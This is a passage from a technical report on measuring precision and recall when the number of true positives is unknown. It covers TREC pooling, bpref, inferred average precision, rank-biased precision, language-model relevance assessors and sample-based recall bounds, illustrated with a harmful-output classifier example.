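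This one value also contributes a large share of the score in real results, especially when a system finds few of the positives. In the TREC-2 tables, it makes up 20% of the sum of the eleven values for INQ001, which retrieved 77% of the known relevant documents, and 35% for a weak run by Bellcore, which retrieved 44%. A classifier that misses most positives therefore gets a larger share of its 11-point score from the top of its ranking, the part that gives the least information about what it missed.

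On a single query, extra positives outside both lists can't change whether A or B has the higher average precision. The precisions at A's ten positives add up to 4.22, and those at B's add up to 6.28. Both sums are divided by the same R, so B's average precision is 1.49 times A's, whatever R is. As with relative recall, the evaluator knows the ratio of the two scores without knowing either score.

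When scores are averaged over several queries, the order of the systems can reverse, because R then determines how much weight each query has. Suppose the ranking above is for one query and R = 10 is correct. On a second query, A finds positives at ranks 1 to 8 and B finds them at ranks 1 to 5. The evaluator believes that this query also has 10 positives, but it has 40, and neither system retrieved any of the extra 30.

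| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First query, R = 10 | 0.422 | 0.628 |
| Second query, assumed R = 10 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| Mean with the assumed R | 0.611 | 0.564 |
| Second query, true R = 40 | 0.200 | 0.125 |
| Mean with the true R | 0.311 | 0.377 |

A has the higher mean with the assumed total, but B has the higher mean with the true one. A would have stayed ahead if R had been too low by a factor of four on both queries. The order can change only when the errors differ between queries, which is likely in practice. For example, nearly all the positives may be on record for a category of harm with obvious wording, but only a small fraction for a subtler one.

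Large differences in average precision between queries are also hard to interpret without R. *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* notes that a single system's average precision can range from 0.1 to 0.7 across queries, and that scores often vary less between systems on one query than they do for one system across queries. Some queries are harder than others, but a query with an incomplete count of positives would also look easier for every system that missed the uncounted ones, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

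### What interpolation hides when labels are missing

A zero at a high recall level can mean that the system never ranked the remaining positives, that it ranked them below the point where the evaluator stopped counting, or that nobody labelled them. The first TREC provides a measured example of the second case. Participants submitted only their top 200 documents for each query, and the evaluation counted everything after that as irrelevant. Harman compared the scores of one system with and without the limit:

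| Recall level | Full ranking | Top 200 only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.821 | 0.821 |
| 0.2 | 0.581 | 0.576 |
| 0.4 | 0.472 | 0.382 |
| 0.6 | 0.368 | 0.177 |
| 0.8 | 0.244 | 0.049 |
| 1.0 | 0.039 | 0.000 |
| 11-point measure | 0.421 | 0.327 |

Both columns are for the same system and relevance labels. The 200-document limit lowered the 11-point measure by more than a fifth, and Harman concluded that the curves were inaccurate beyond a recall of about 40%. The cause is partly arithmetical, since even a perfect list of 200 reaches a recall of only 40% if a query has 500 relevant documents. TREC-2 raised the limit to 1,000 documents, which, according to NIST, solved most of the problem.

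Harman argued that the error was not serious for comparing systems within TREC-1, because the limit applied to all of them. This holds only if the limit lowered each system's scores by about the same amount, and judging by her graphs, it may not have. One of the three best runs with manually written queries had lower precision than the other two at low recall and higher precision at high recall, where the limit had the largest effect. Some systems also returned fewer than 200 documents, sometimes as few as ten, because they rejected weak matches. The evaluation counted everything after the last document returned as irrelevant too, which severely lowered some scores.

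Unjudged items inside the ranking cause a different problem. Suppose nobody has labelled the items at ranks 2 to 11 in system A's ranking, and the evaluator counts them as negative. On the saw-tooth curve, precision falls from 1.00 at rank 1 to 0.09 at rank 11, so a reader can see a long stretch without a positive and may ask whether anyone checked it. The interpolated curve doesn't show this stretch. It drops to 0.50 and stays flat, because the precision at rank 20 determines the value at nine of the eleven recall levels. If all ten unjudged items are positive and there are no other unlabelled positives, the ranking is perfect and its 11-point score is 1.00 instead of 0.591.

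Discovering a new positive can raise or lower a score, depending on where it is. Average precision makes this easy to calculate. Let S be the sum of the precisions at the known positives, so average precision is S / R. Labelling one more item as a positive adds 1 to the total and adds some amount g to the sum:

new average precision = (S + g) / (R + 1)

Average precision rises if g is greater than its old value and falls if g is smaller. In the textbook ranking with R = 5, S is 2.9 and average precision is 0.58. If the document at rank 4 turns out to be relevant, precision there is 3/4, and precision at each later positive rises because there is one more positive above it, so g is 0.75 + 1/6 + 1/10 + 1/15 = 1.08 and average precision rises to 0.66. If the document at rank 14 turns out to be relevant, g is only 0.42 and average precision falls to 0.55. If the new relevant document is not in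 the ranking at all, g is 0 and average precision falls to 0.48.

An evaluator who finds more positives can't assume that the published score was too high, because labels for highly ranked items usually raise the score, while positives found among the rejected items always lower it. Measures designed for partly judged rankings, such as bpref and inferred average precision, treat unjudged items differently, but evaluators still have to estimate the undiscovered positives.

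### Reporting a curve when the total is unknown

The simplest solution is to plot precision against rank. TREC's reports already provide the data, since they list precision at nine cut-offs from 5 to 1,000 documents. In the sample report in *Common Evaluation Measures*, precision falls from 0.43 at 5 documents to 0.21 at 100 and 0.05 at 1,000. At the last cut-off, the system had found about 52 relevant documents per query. R is needed only to convert this count into recall. The assessors knew of about 93 relevant documents per query, so the system found 56% of the known total. Undiscovered relevant documents outside the top 1,000 would lower this percentage without changing the graph.

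Plotting precision against the number of positives found keeps the familiar shape of the precision-recall curve. The horizontal axis then shows 1, 2, 3 and so on instead of 1/R, 2/R, 3/R, and the interpolation rule works in the same way, using the highest precision at that number of positives or any larger number. For the two systems compared earlier, the graph looks the same whether R is 10 or 100:

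| Positives found | Interpolated precision, A | Interpolated precision, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2–3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4–10 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The graph shows that A is better for someone who needs only one positive and B is better for someone who needs more. The 11-point measure combines these two conclusions with weights that depend on R, so the order changes when R does. Readers can also test their own assumptions about the total by dividing the numbers on the horizontal axis by any proposed R, which gives the corresponding precision-recall curve.

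If readers need recall itself, for example to decide whether a filter catches enough harmful outputs, the evaluator can draw the curve once for a low R and once for a high one. The lowest possible R is the number of confirmed positives. The high value must come from another source, such as a labelled sample of the rejected items or bounds calculated from known positives. In the running example, the curve for R = 6,000 ends at a recall of 100% and a precision of 60%. If the high value is 60,000, the second curve ends at the same precision but a recall of 10%. If the true R is between the two values and reviewers have labelled all of the flagged outputs, the true curve lies between the two curves. If some flagged outputs are unjudged, precision is uncertain as well.

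Both curves should stop at the last confirmed positive. The classifier's precision beyond rank 10,000 hasn't been measured, and continuing the curves along the bottom of the graph would wrongly imply that it had been measured as 0. An ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate, has the same problem as a precision-recall curve, except that recall is on the vertical axis, so a larger R compresses the curve downwards instead of to the left.

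For average precision, the evaluator can publish the sum of precisions and the number of known positives along with the score. If a report gives a sum of 2.9 and 5 known positives for a score of 0.58, and someone later finds five more relevant documents outside the ranking, readers can correct the score to 0.29. For a mean over several queries, the report needs both numbers for each query, because the mean alone can't be corrected when the totals are wrong by different factors. The 11-point measure has no equivalent single sum, so readers need the ranks of the positives, or at least the whole interpolated curve, to recalculate it for a different total.

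## Pooled judgments and measures for partly judged rankings

TREC publishes recall figures for collections that nobody has read in full. To calculate them, it counts the relevant documents found in judgment pools and treats every document outside the pools as irrelevant.

### How pooling works

The Cranfield experiments of the 1960s tested search methods on 1,400 documents, few enough to label every one for each of 225 queries (Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues, *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents*). The average TREC collection has about 800,000 documents and 50 queries (Buckley and Voorhees, *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, 2004). Labeling it completely would take 40 million judgments. At 30 seconds each, one person would need more than 160 years of work to make them.

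To build a pool, the organisers give many research teams the same documents and queries, and each team submits one or more runs. For each query, the organisers merge the top d documents from every contributing run, often the top 100, into one list without duplicates. Assessors label every document on the list, and the number they find relevant, R_pool, is used in place of R. If the labels are correct, R_pool cannot exceed R, so a system whose results all have labels gets a recall that is either right or too high.

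At TREC-8, 70 runs each contributed up to 100 documents per query, so a pool could have held 7,000 different documents. Buckley and Voorhees put the usual size of a TREC pool at only 1,000 to 2,000, because the systems return many of the same documents. This overlap leaves fewer documents to judge, but systems that find the same documents may also miss the same ones.

The company's old and new classifiers together found 8,200 harmful outputs, which form a small pool of this kind. If a third classifier added another 1,000 harmful outputs to the pool, pooled recall would fall from 73% to 65% for the old classifier and from 88% to 78% for the new one, even though neither had changed.

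### Reliable comparisons and overestimated recall

Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, examined whether TREC's pools gave trustworthy results. He concluded that the measured relative performance of systems appeared reliable but that recall was overestimated, because the assessors had probably missed many relevant documents.

Zobel tested the comparisons by leaving out one run at a time. An evaluator removes from the pool every document that only this run contributed, rescores the run as if it had arrived after the assessors finished, and compares the new score with the original. A large drop means the pool is unfair to runs that did not contribute to it. Lu, Moffat and Culpepper report in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics* that Zobel's experiments indicated that comparisons were unbiased on newspaper collections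 with pools 100 documents deep.

The company can run the same test without buying any labels. A pool built from the old classifier alone would be strongly biased against the new one. The new classifier's flagged outputs would include 5,000 known harmful ones instead of 7,200, so its measured precision would be 33% instead of 48%.

However, the test measures only how much each system adds to what the others found. Positives that every system misses are absent from every version of the pool, so a small drop would not show that the pool was complete. Zobel's two conclusions are therefore compatible, because his pools could allow fair comparisons between similar systems and still leave out many relevant documents.

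NIST, summarizing Zobel's study, adds that the missing documents were spread roughly evenly across systems but very unevenly across queries. An even spread across systems helps preserve their order on each query, but an uneven spread across queries can reverse the order of two systems' mean scores, as in the earlier example with average precision.

Lu and colleagues later repeated the test on ClueWeb, a much larger collection of web pages with shallower pools. They also left out all of one team's runs at a time, which is a harder test because a team's runs often resemble one another and can keep each other's documents in the pool. The table shows the average change in a left-out run's average precision and in its rank among the systems.

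| | TREC-8 | ClueWeb 2009 | ClueWeb 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of pool and of scoring | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Score change, one run left out | −1.3% | −23.3% | −17.5% |
| Places moved, one run left out | 0.7 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Score change, one team left out | −4.4% | −48.8% | −42.7% |
| Places moved, one team left out | 1.8 | 9.6 | 5.4 |

The ClueWeb 2009 comparison had only 32 runs, so a move of nearly ten places could take a system from the top third to the middle of the table. The TREC-8 figures are for the shallowest of the three pools, so pool depth alone doesn't explain the difference. Lu and colleagues also cite earlier research that found bias in newer, larger collections with pools 55 to 100 documents deep, and conclude that there is no good rule of thumb for choosing a depth.

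A high rate of relevant documents among those newly judged is a more direct sign that a pool is missing many others. When Lu and colleagues increased the depth of the ClueWeb pools from 4 to 10, more than a quarter of the added documents were relevant. They estimated that a fifth of the unjudged documents in the runs' top 50 could also be relevant, which would double the number of known relevant documents. Recall calculated from these pools would then be at least twice the true value.

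### Removing labels at random

Buckley and Voorhees designed a measure, bpref, that uses only judged documents. It checks how often a system ranks a judged irrelevant document above a relevant one. In this report's notation,

bpref = (1 / R_pool) × sum over known positives retrieved of (1 − n / R_pool)

Here n is the number of judged negatives ranked above the positive, counting only the first R_pool judged negatives in the list. A known positive adds 1 to the sum if no judged negatives rank above it, and 0 if at least R_pool of them do or if the system never retrieved it. Inserting unjudged items into the ranking doesn't change the score.

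When only one or two positives are known, bpref compares very few pairs of items, so Buckley and Voorhees used a variant called bpref-10 in their experiments. It divides n by 10 + R_pool and counts the first 10 + R_pool judged negatives.

They tested it on the runs and labels from three TREC collections. For each query, they shuffled the relevant and the judged irrelevant documents separately and kept the first 90% of each list, then 80%, and so on in 16 steps down to 1%. Every query kept at least one relevant document and ten irrelevant ones. They scored all the runs at each step and compared the resulting order of the runs with their order under the full set of labels.

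The comparison used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for random ones. With the 124 runs from TREC-8, a τ of 0.9 means that the two rankings disagree on the order of about 380 of the 7,626 pairs of runs. Buckley and Voorhees treat orders with a τ above 0.9 as equivalent and those below 0.8 as noticeably different.

Average precision, R-precision (precision at rank R) and precision at 10 all fell as labels were removed. Precision at 10 fell because, if half of the relevant documents lose their labels at random, the top ten contains half as many labelled relevant documents on average. bpref-10 rose, but more slowly than the other measures fell, except when very few labels remained. This stability keeps bpref-10 scores comparable enough to average across queries when some queries have more complete labels than others.

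bpref-10 also preserved the order of the runs best overall. Its τ stayed above 0.9 until only 50% of the labels were left in TREC-10, the noisiest collection, and until 25% were left in TREC-8. There was one exception. With 40% of the labels or fewer in TREC-10, precision at 10 had a slightly higher τ, though it had already dropped at the first cuts.

The results for the smallest sets show little about the effect of missing labels itself, because any measure is unstable when a query has so few relevant documents. With 5% of the labels, between 26% and 40% of the queries had only one relevant document left.

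Precision at 10 was noisy even with all the labels. The next table shows how much two runs' mean scores must differ for 95% confidence that one run is better, both as an absolute difference and as a percentage of the best run's score.

| | TREC-8 | TREC-10 | TREC-12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 528,000 | 1,700,000 | 528,000 |
| Queries | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Precision at 10 | 0.093 (12.9%) | 0.077 (16.5%) | 0.047 (9.6%) |
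| Average precision | 0.040 (9.7%) | 0.047 (16.6%) | 0.024 (7.7%) |
| bpref-10 | 0.041 (9.3%) | 0.051 (15.8%) | 0.025 (7.7%) |

In TREC-8, one system had to average nearly one more relevant document in its top ten than another, over 50 queries, before the difference was convincing. Doubling the number of queries reduced this margin considerably. In relative terms, precision at 10 was noisier than average precision in two of the collections and about as noisy in TREC-10.

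### Inferred average precision and condensed lists

bpref can put systems in order, but its value doesn't estimate any familiar quantity. Yilmaz and Aslam, in *Inferred AP*, instead estimate the average precision that the full pool would have given. They start by describing average precision as the result of a random experiment: pick a relevant document at random, pick a rank at random between the top of the list and that document, and check whether the document at that rank is relevant. The chance of a "yes" is the average precision.

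When assessors have labelled only a random sample of the pool, the sample can supply this chance. For a known positive at rank k, inferred average precision uses

estimated precision at k = (1 + m × s) / k

where m is the number of items above rank k that belong to the pool, labelled or not, and s is the share of positives among the labelled ones. The 1 is the known positive itself, and m × s is the estimated number of positives above it. Items outside the pool count as negative. The score is the mean of these estimates over all known positives, with 0 for any that the system didn't retrieve. A small constant added to the counts prevents division by zero when no item above rank k has a label.

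A simpler approach removes the unjudged items and applies an ordinary measure to the shortened ranking, called a condensed list. This treats the unjudged items as if positives were about as common among them as among their judged neighbours.

Suppose assessors have judged the items at ranks 1 and 4 of a ranking positive and those at ranks 2 and 5 negative. They have not judged the item at rank 3 or anything below rank 5, and they know of no other positives, so R_pool is 2.

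| Treatment of the item at rank 3 | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as negative | (1 + 2/4) / 2 | 0.75 |
| Remove it | (1 + 2/3) / 2 | 0.83 |
| Infer, if it was in the pool | (1 + 2.5/4) / 2 | 0.81 |
| Infer, if it was outside the pool | (1 + 2/4) / 2 | 0.75 |
| bpref | (1 + 1/2) / 2 | 0.75 |

If all the other unjudged items are negative, the true average precision is 0.75 when the item at rank 3 is negative and (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.81 when it is positive. The condensed list gives a higher score than either because removing that item moves the second known positive up to rank 3. The bpref score matches one of the true values only by coincidence.

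Yilmaz and Aslam repeated the random-removal experiment on TREC-8 and compared both measures with average precision under the full labels:

| Labels kept | Typical error, inferred | Typical error, bpref-10 | τ, inferred | τ, bpref-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.027 | 0.148 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 0.046 | 0.197 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The typical errors are root-mean-square errors. This comparison is somewhat unfair to bpref, which was not meant to estimate average precision. The two measures put the systems in a similar order, with a small advantage for inferred average precision. The reference score also assumes that the full pool contains every relevant document. Inferred average precision can make up for labelling only part of the pool, but it doesn't correct the overestimate that Zobel found.

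According to Lu and colleagues, Sakai found in a 2007 comparison that existing measures applied to condensed lists separated systems better than bpref did.

### Rank-biased precision and its residual

Rank-biased precision doesn't use R at all. Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Rank-Biased Precision for Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, object that people using a search system cannot judge its recall, so recall is a poor measure of their satisfaction, and that average precision has the same problem. Their measure assumes that a person reads the first result and then continues from each result to the next with a fixed probability p, the persistence. With r_i equal to 1 for a positive at rank i and 0 for a negative,

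rank-biased precision = (1 − p) × sum over ranks i of r_i × p^(i − 1)

The weights (1 − p) × p^(i − 1) add up to 1 over an infinite ranking. Each unjudged item could add at most its own weight to the score, so the missing labels could raise the score by at most the sum of the unjudged items' weights. This sum is called the residual.

For the ranking above, with a persistence of 0.8, the calculation is as follows.

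| Rank | Weight | Label | Known score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | positive | 0.200 | |
| 2 | 0.160 | negative | 0 | |
| 3 | 0.128 | unjudged | | 0.128 |
| 4 | 0.102 | positive | 0.102 | |
| 5 | 0.082 | negative | 0 | |
| 6 and below | 0.328 | unjudged | | 0.328 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 0.302 | 0.456 |

The score lies between 0.302, if every unjudged item is negative, and 0.302 + 0.456 = 0.758, if every one is positive. Most of the 0.456 residual comes from the unread part of the list. Labeling the item at rank 3 would reduce the residual by 0.128, and labeling those at ranks 6 to 8 would reduce it by 0.160.

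If assessors judge the first n ranks completely, the residual is p^n, where p is the persistence. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 21 labels per query at a persistence of 0.8 and 90 at 0.95. An evaluator with a pool 20 documents deep can therefore measure quite precisely what an impatient reader sees, but not what a thorough one sees.

The total number of positives still affects how to interpret the score, as it does for precision at k. A perfect ranking of R positives scores 1 − p^R, where p is the persistence. With p = 0.8, that is 0.36 if only two positives exist and almost 1 if there are hundreds, so a score of 0.302 could be close to the best possible or far below it.

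Park replaces the bounds with an interval by assuming that each unjudged item is positive with the same probability q. For 50 queries with a persistence of 0.8 and labels for the top ten of 100 documents, the missing labels could raise the mean score by at most 0.107. If q is 0.2, Park's formulas give an expected increase of 0.021, plus or minus 0.004. If q is 0.5, the expected increase is 0.054, far outside that interval. The interval is narrow because it accounts for chance variation between documents but not for uncertainty about q, which is usually larger.

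### Gaps that fall on new kinds of system

Buckley and Voorhees, like Yilmaz and Aslam, removed labels at random, so every system lost about the same share of its labels. In practice, a pool leaves few results unjudged for the systems that contributed to it and many for a system that works differently.

bpref depends on the assumption that, for a given system and rank, a relevant document is as likely to have a label as an irrelevant one. Buckley and Voorhees warned that a good and sufficiently novel system might violate this. They had some evidence that the problem was small, since 54 of the 124 runs from TREC-8 had not contributed to the pool and bpref still agreed closely with average precision. But average precision used the same pool, and many of those runs probably resembled the ones that had contributed. They asked for more investigation before anyone relied on bpref for novel systems.

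TREC-COVID, a collection of coronavirus research, is a real example of incomplete judgments. Its organisers worked under time pressure. Thakur and colleagues later tested dense retrievers on it, which use a neural network to match queries and documents by meaning and can find documents that share no words with the query. Fröbe and colleagues report that these systems returned many unjudged documents that turned out to be relevant. In the four runs with the most unjudged documents, 9% to 32% of the results had no label.

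Fröbe and colleagues compare how often unjudged documents were relevant in TREC-COVID and in three older collections, where they simulated the gaps by leaving out one team at a time:

| Collection | Relevant share of the pool | Relevant share of unjudged documents |
|---|---|---|
| Robust04 (newspapers) | 20% | 4% |
| ClueWeb09 | 26% | 20% |
| ClueWeb12 | 36% | 33% |
| TREC-COVID | 37% | 25% |

Counting unjudged documents as irrelevant is nearly right for Robust04 and clearly wrong for the other three. In TREC-COVID, 23% of all unjudged documents had the highest grade of relevance, a slightly larger share than in the pool, so the relevant documents without labels weren't borderline cases.

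A little algebra shows which way each treatment errs. Let u be the unjudged share of a system's top k, j the precision among its judged items and v the precision among its unjudged ones. Then

true precision at k = (1 − u) × j + u × v

Counting unjudged items as negative drops the second term, so the result is too low by u × v. Removing them gives j, which is too high by u × (j − v) if positives are less common among the unjudged items than among the judged ones, and too low if they are more common.

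Suppose a new dense retriever has u = 0.32, j = 0.70 and v = 0.25. Its true precision is 0.56, but it scores 0.48 if the evaluator counts unjudged documents as irrelevant and 0.70 if the evaluator removes them. The first method wrongly ranks it below an older, fully judged system with a precision of 0.52, and the second wrongly ranks it above another such system with a precision of 0.62.

Inferred average precision doesn't solve the problem because its formula counts documents outside the pool as irrelevant. Fröbe and colleagues also note that a new system's documents had no defined probability of entering the original sample.

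The bounds on rank-biased precision remain valid because they assume nothing about the missing labels. But they are wider for the new system, often wide enough to overlap the older system's score and leave the comparison undecided. Lu and colleagues found that leaving one team out of the ClueWeb 2009 pool lowered the rank-biased precision of that team's runs by 41% at a persistence of 0.8. Anyone who reported only the lower bound would mistake the whole drop for poor performance.

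Measures that compare a ranking with the best possible one don't even have simple bounds. One of the most common is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which adds up points for each document's grade of relevance, with less credit at lower ranks, and divides the total by the score of an ideal ordering. In an example from Fröbe and colleagues, a system returns one slightly relevant document followed by an unjudged one. If the unjudged document counts as irrelevant, the ranking looks ideal and scores 1.00. If it is more relevant than the first, the ideal ordering would put it on top, and the true score is 0.80, below the apparent lower bound of 1.00.

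Fröbe and colleagues propose drawing labels for the unjudged documents at random, in proportion to how often each grade occurs in the pool, in the system's own judged results or in both. Repeating this 1,000 times gives a distribution of possible scores. In their tests, the most likely score was more accurate than one from a condensed list. But the method still assumes that unjudged documents resemble judged ones. It also keeps the number of documents of each grade in the pool fixed so that scores remain comparable, which means it cannot correct the total number of relevant documents.

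New labels can correct the comparison, and collecting them may take little time. If 32% of a system's top ten results have no label, a test with 50 queries needs only 160 more judgments, or about 80 minutes at 30 seconds each. Fröbe and colleagues caution that late judgments can be inconsistent with the original ones. The new positives also raise R_pool, so the evaluator has to recalculate every older system's recall. If the evaluator adds labels only for the new system's results, the enlarged pool may favour that system over older ones whose lower-ranked results remain unjudged.

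The age and size of a collection therefore affect whether its labels are suitable for evaluating a new system. Fröbe, Parry and colleagues note in *Corpus Subsampling* that recent results support treating TREC-8's pool as essentially complete, but that this assumption may not hold for collections that are large, diverse or built in a hurry.

### Language models as assessors

Evaluators can also predict the missing labels automatically from the existing judgments. *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements* (Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues, 2007) found that this gave more accurate evaluations than bpref, especially when the pool had many labels but was strongly biased against some systems. Evaluators now often ask a large language model to label each pair of query and document instead. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted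 LLMs* (2025) argues that a separate classifier for each topic judges relevance better than a general model with a prompt.

Language models tend to call too many documents relevant. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of a Brazilian Portuguese test collection, found this positive bias and suggests that it may extend to other subjects. Asking the model for a rationale produced more accurate and stable rankings of systems than a simple prompt did, but it didn't reduce the bias in individual labels. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examines the same bias.

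The effect on precision depends on two rates. If the model recognises a share h of the true positives and wrongly accepts a share f of the negatives, then

measured precision = h × true precision + f × (1 − true precision)

Suppose h is 0.9 and f is 0.2. Two systems with true precisions of 0.30 and 0.20 then score 0.41 and 0.34. Both figures are too high, but the order is correct. If the model accepts 30% of the second system's irrelevant documents instead of 20%, that system scores 0.42 and appears better.

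Such a difference could easily arise, because a language model may judge a text relevant for the same reason that the system returned it. The risk is greatest when the judge and the system are built on similar models. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) considers using re-rankers, which search systems already use to reorder their results, as assessors. If a system contained the same re-ranker, that model would be assessing results it had helped to rank.

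*NormasTCU* reports that the model's labels were adequate for comparing systems by nDCG at 10 and by mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document), but not by precision or recall at 10. This may be because good systems concentrate truly relevant documents in the first few places, which count most in nDCG and mean reciprocal rank. Precision at 10 gives a wrongly accepted document at rank 10 as much weight as a relevant one at rank 1.

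With correct labels, R_pool is a lower limit on R, but if a model labels too many documents as relevant, R_pool can be higher than R and make recall look too low. Suppose a pool of 1,500 documents contains 90 relevant ones, and a model labels 90% of those and 5% of the rest as relevant. It would count 81 + 70.5, or about 152 relevant documents, which is 68% too many.

High agreement with human assessors doesn't rule this out. In the example, the model and the assessors would agree on 95% of the documents, mostly because both reject the many irrelevant ones. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, would be 0.64. Neither figure shows that nearly all the model's errors go in one direction. An evaluator should therefore report, for each system, how many negatives the model accepted and how many positives it rejected.

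Taking a majority vote among several models may not help much either. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) cites a study by Fröbe, Parry, Schlatt and colleagues whose title states that language-model assessors agree with one another more than with human assessors. If the models make the same mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right.

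*NormasTCU* still treats complete labels from several human experts as the standard, and recommends testing a labelling model on the whole task its labels are meant for. For a new retriever, that task is comparing it fairly with older systems. An evaluator can test whether the model's labels allow a fair comparison by having people label separate random samples of the model-labelled documents from the new system's results and from the older systems' results. If the model labels irrelevant documents as relevant more often for one system than for another, its labels are distorting the comparison.

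## Estimating recall by sampling the rejected items

A judgment pool contains only items that some system ranked highly, so it omits positives that every system missed. To estimate how many positives were missed, reviewers have to label a random sample of the items that the classifier rejected. A few thousand labels can be enough for a rough estimate of recall, but only if the classifier has found many positives relative to the number of items it rejected.

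### Why labels on flagged items cannot limit the misses

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels on flagged items cannot rule out very low recall. Their proof covers any procedure that calculates an upper limit on the number of misses from those labels, the classifier's decision on every item and unlimited unlabelled data. The limit must be correct with a stated probability, such as 95%, wherever the positives are.

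The proof compares the real collection with an imaginary one in which every flagged item keeps its true label but every rejected item is a positive. The procedure receives the same data from both collections, so it calculates the same limit for both. In the imaginary collection, that limit is correct only if it is at least as large as the number of rejected items. In the running example, the company knew before labelling any outputs that there could be at most 990,000 misses, because 990,000 items were rejected. A valid procedure would therefore have to report a limit at least that high at least 95% of the time, even if the classifier had missed nothing.

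Methods that avoid labelling rejected items depend on assumptions about where positives can be, and such an assumption would rule out the imaginary collection. User reports can show that some misses exist, but not that there are few others.

### The smallest number of labels that could be enough

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that fewer than m of the N0 rejected items are positives. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove a lower limit on the work this takes when the classifier has in fact missed nothing:

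average number of rejected items labelled ≥ (1 − β − δ) × N0 / m

Here δ is the highest acceptable chance of giving this assurance when there are m or more misses, and β is the highest acceptable chance of failing to give it when there are none.

To see why, suppose an auditor labels T rejected items, finds no positives and concludes that there are fewer than m misses. Now suppose that m of the rejected items, chosen at random, were positives instead. The chance that the auditor's T items include any of them is at most m × T / N0. If they include none, the auditor sees the same labels as before and reaches the same conclusion, which is now false. T therefore has to be large enough to make this unlikely. The limit still holds if the auditor uses earlier labels to choose the next item, or also labels every flagged item.

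A simple random sample comes within a constant factor of this minimum. If the sample contains no positives, N0 × (1 − δ^(1/m)) labels are enough. The table applies both formulas to the running example, with δ and β both set to 5%.

| Show that misses are fewer than | Recall is then at least | Minimum labels for any method | Labels in a random sample with no positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85.7% | 891 | about 2,960 |
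| 100 | 98.4% | 8,910 | about 29,200 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 89,100 | about 256,300 |

Showing that there are a tenth as many missed positives takes roughly ten times as many labels. Guaranteeing near-perfect recall on a large collection therefore takes almost as much work as reading a large part of it.

### The two-sample estimate

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, describes how to estimate recall from two random samples. Reviewers label n1 of the N1 flagged items and find r1 positives, then label n0 of the N0 rejected items and find r0 positives. They scale each result up to the size of its pile:

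estimated positives among flagged items = N1 × r1 / n1

estimated positives among rejected items = N0 × r0 / n0

estimated recall = estimated positives among flagged items / (estimated positives among flagged items + estimated positives among rejected items)

The fraction r0 / n0 estimates the missed-positive rate, which lawyers call elusion. In the running example, reviewers have read every flagged output, so the count of 6,000 positives among them is exact. Suppose they also label 3,000 of the 990,000 rejected outputs and find three harmful ones. The estimated missed-positive rate is then 0.1%, which gives an estimated 990 misses and an estimated recall of 6,000 / 6,990, or 86%.

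A low missed-positive rate doesn't guarantee high recall. If R is 12,000, the rate is only 0.6%, but the classifier has missed half of the harmful outputs.

The estimate of recall tends to be too high when samples are small. In one of Webber's examples, a search returns 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant. The 100,000 documents it doesn't return include another 3,000 relevant ones, so true recall is 25%. With 100 labeled documents from each group, the estimate averages 31%. About one in 20 samples of the unreturned documents contains no relevant ones, which makes the estimate 100%.

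Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own searches a reason to take smaller samples, because a smaller sample is less likely to contain a miss. If R is 12,000 in the running example, true recall is 50%, but about one in six random samples of 300 rejected outputs would contain no harmful ones, giving a recall estimate of 100%.

### What a clean or nearly clean sample proves

A one-sided bound removes this incentive, because it gets worse as the sample shrinks. Suppose a random sample of n rejected items contains no positives. If the true missed-positive rate is p, the chance of such a sample is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

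upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

This approximation is known as the rule of three. If 300 labeled items include no positives, the missed-positive rate is at most about 1%, and if 3,000 include none, it is at most about 0.1%. The size of the rejected pile barely affects this rate, but a larger pile contains more missed positives at the same rate.

If the sample does contain positives, the same reasoning gives the exact binomial, or Clopper-Pearson, bound. This is the highest rate at which a sample would still have a 5% chance of containing so few positives. The bound is called "exact" because it is correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the true rate. The table shows the results for 3,000 rejected outputs in the running example.

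| Positives in the sample | Estimated misses | Estimated recall | Upper bound on misses | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 990 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 330 | 0.95 | 1,560 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 990 | 0.86 | 2,560 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 3,300 | 0.65 | 5,590 | 0.52 |
| 18 | 5,940 | 0.50 | 8,800 | 0.41 |

The company could therefore report a recall of at least 0.86 after finding no positives in the sample. After finding three, its best estimate would be 0.86, but it could report a lower bound of only about 0.70. The last row is close to what the company should expect if R is 12,000.

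A clean sample proves much less for a stricter classifier. Suppose the company raises the threshold so that the classifier flags 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are harmful. A clean sample of 3,000 from the 999,000 rejected outputs still allows for nearly 1,000 misses, so recall could be as low as 600 / 1,597, or 0.38. Showing that recall is at least 0.86 would take about 30,000 clean labels, because the stricter classifier finds a tenth as many harmful outputs and the limit on misses must shrink in proportion.

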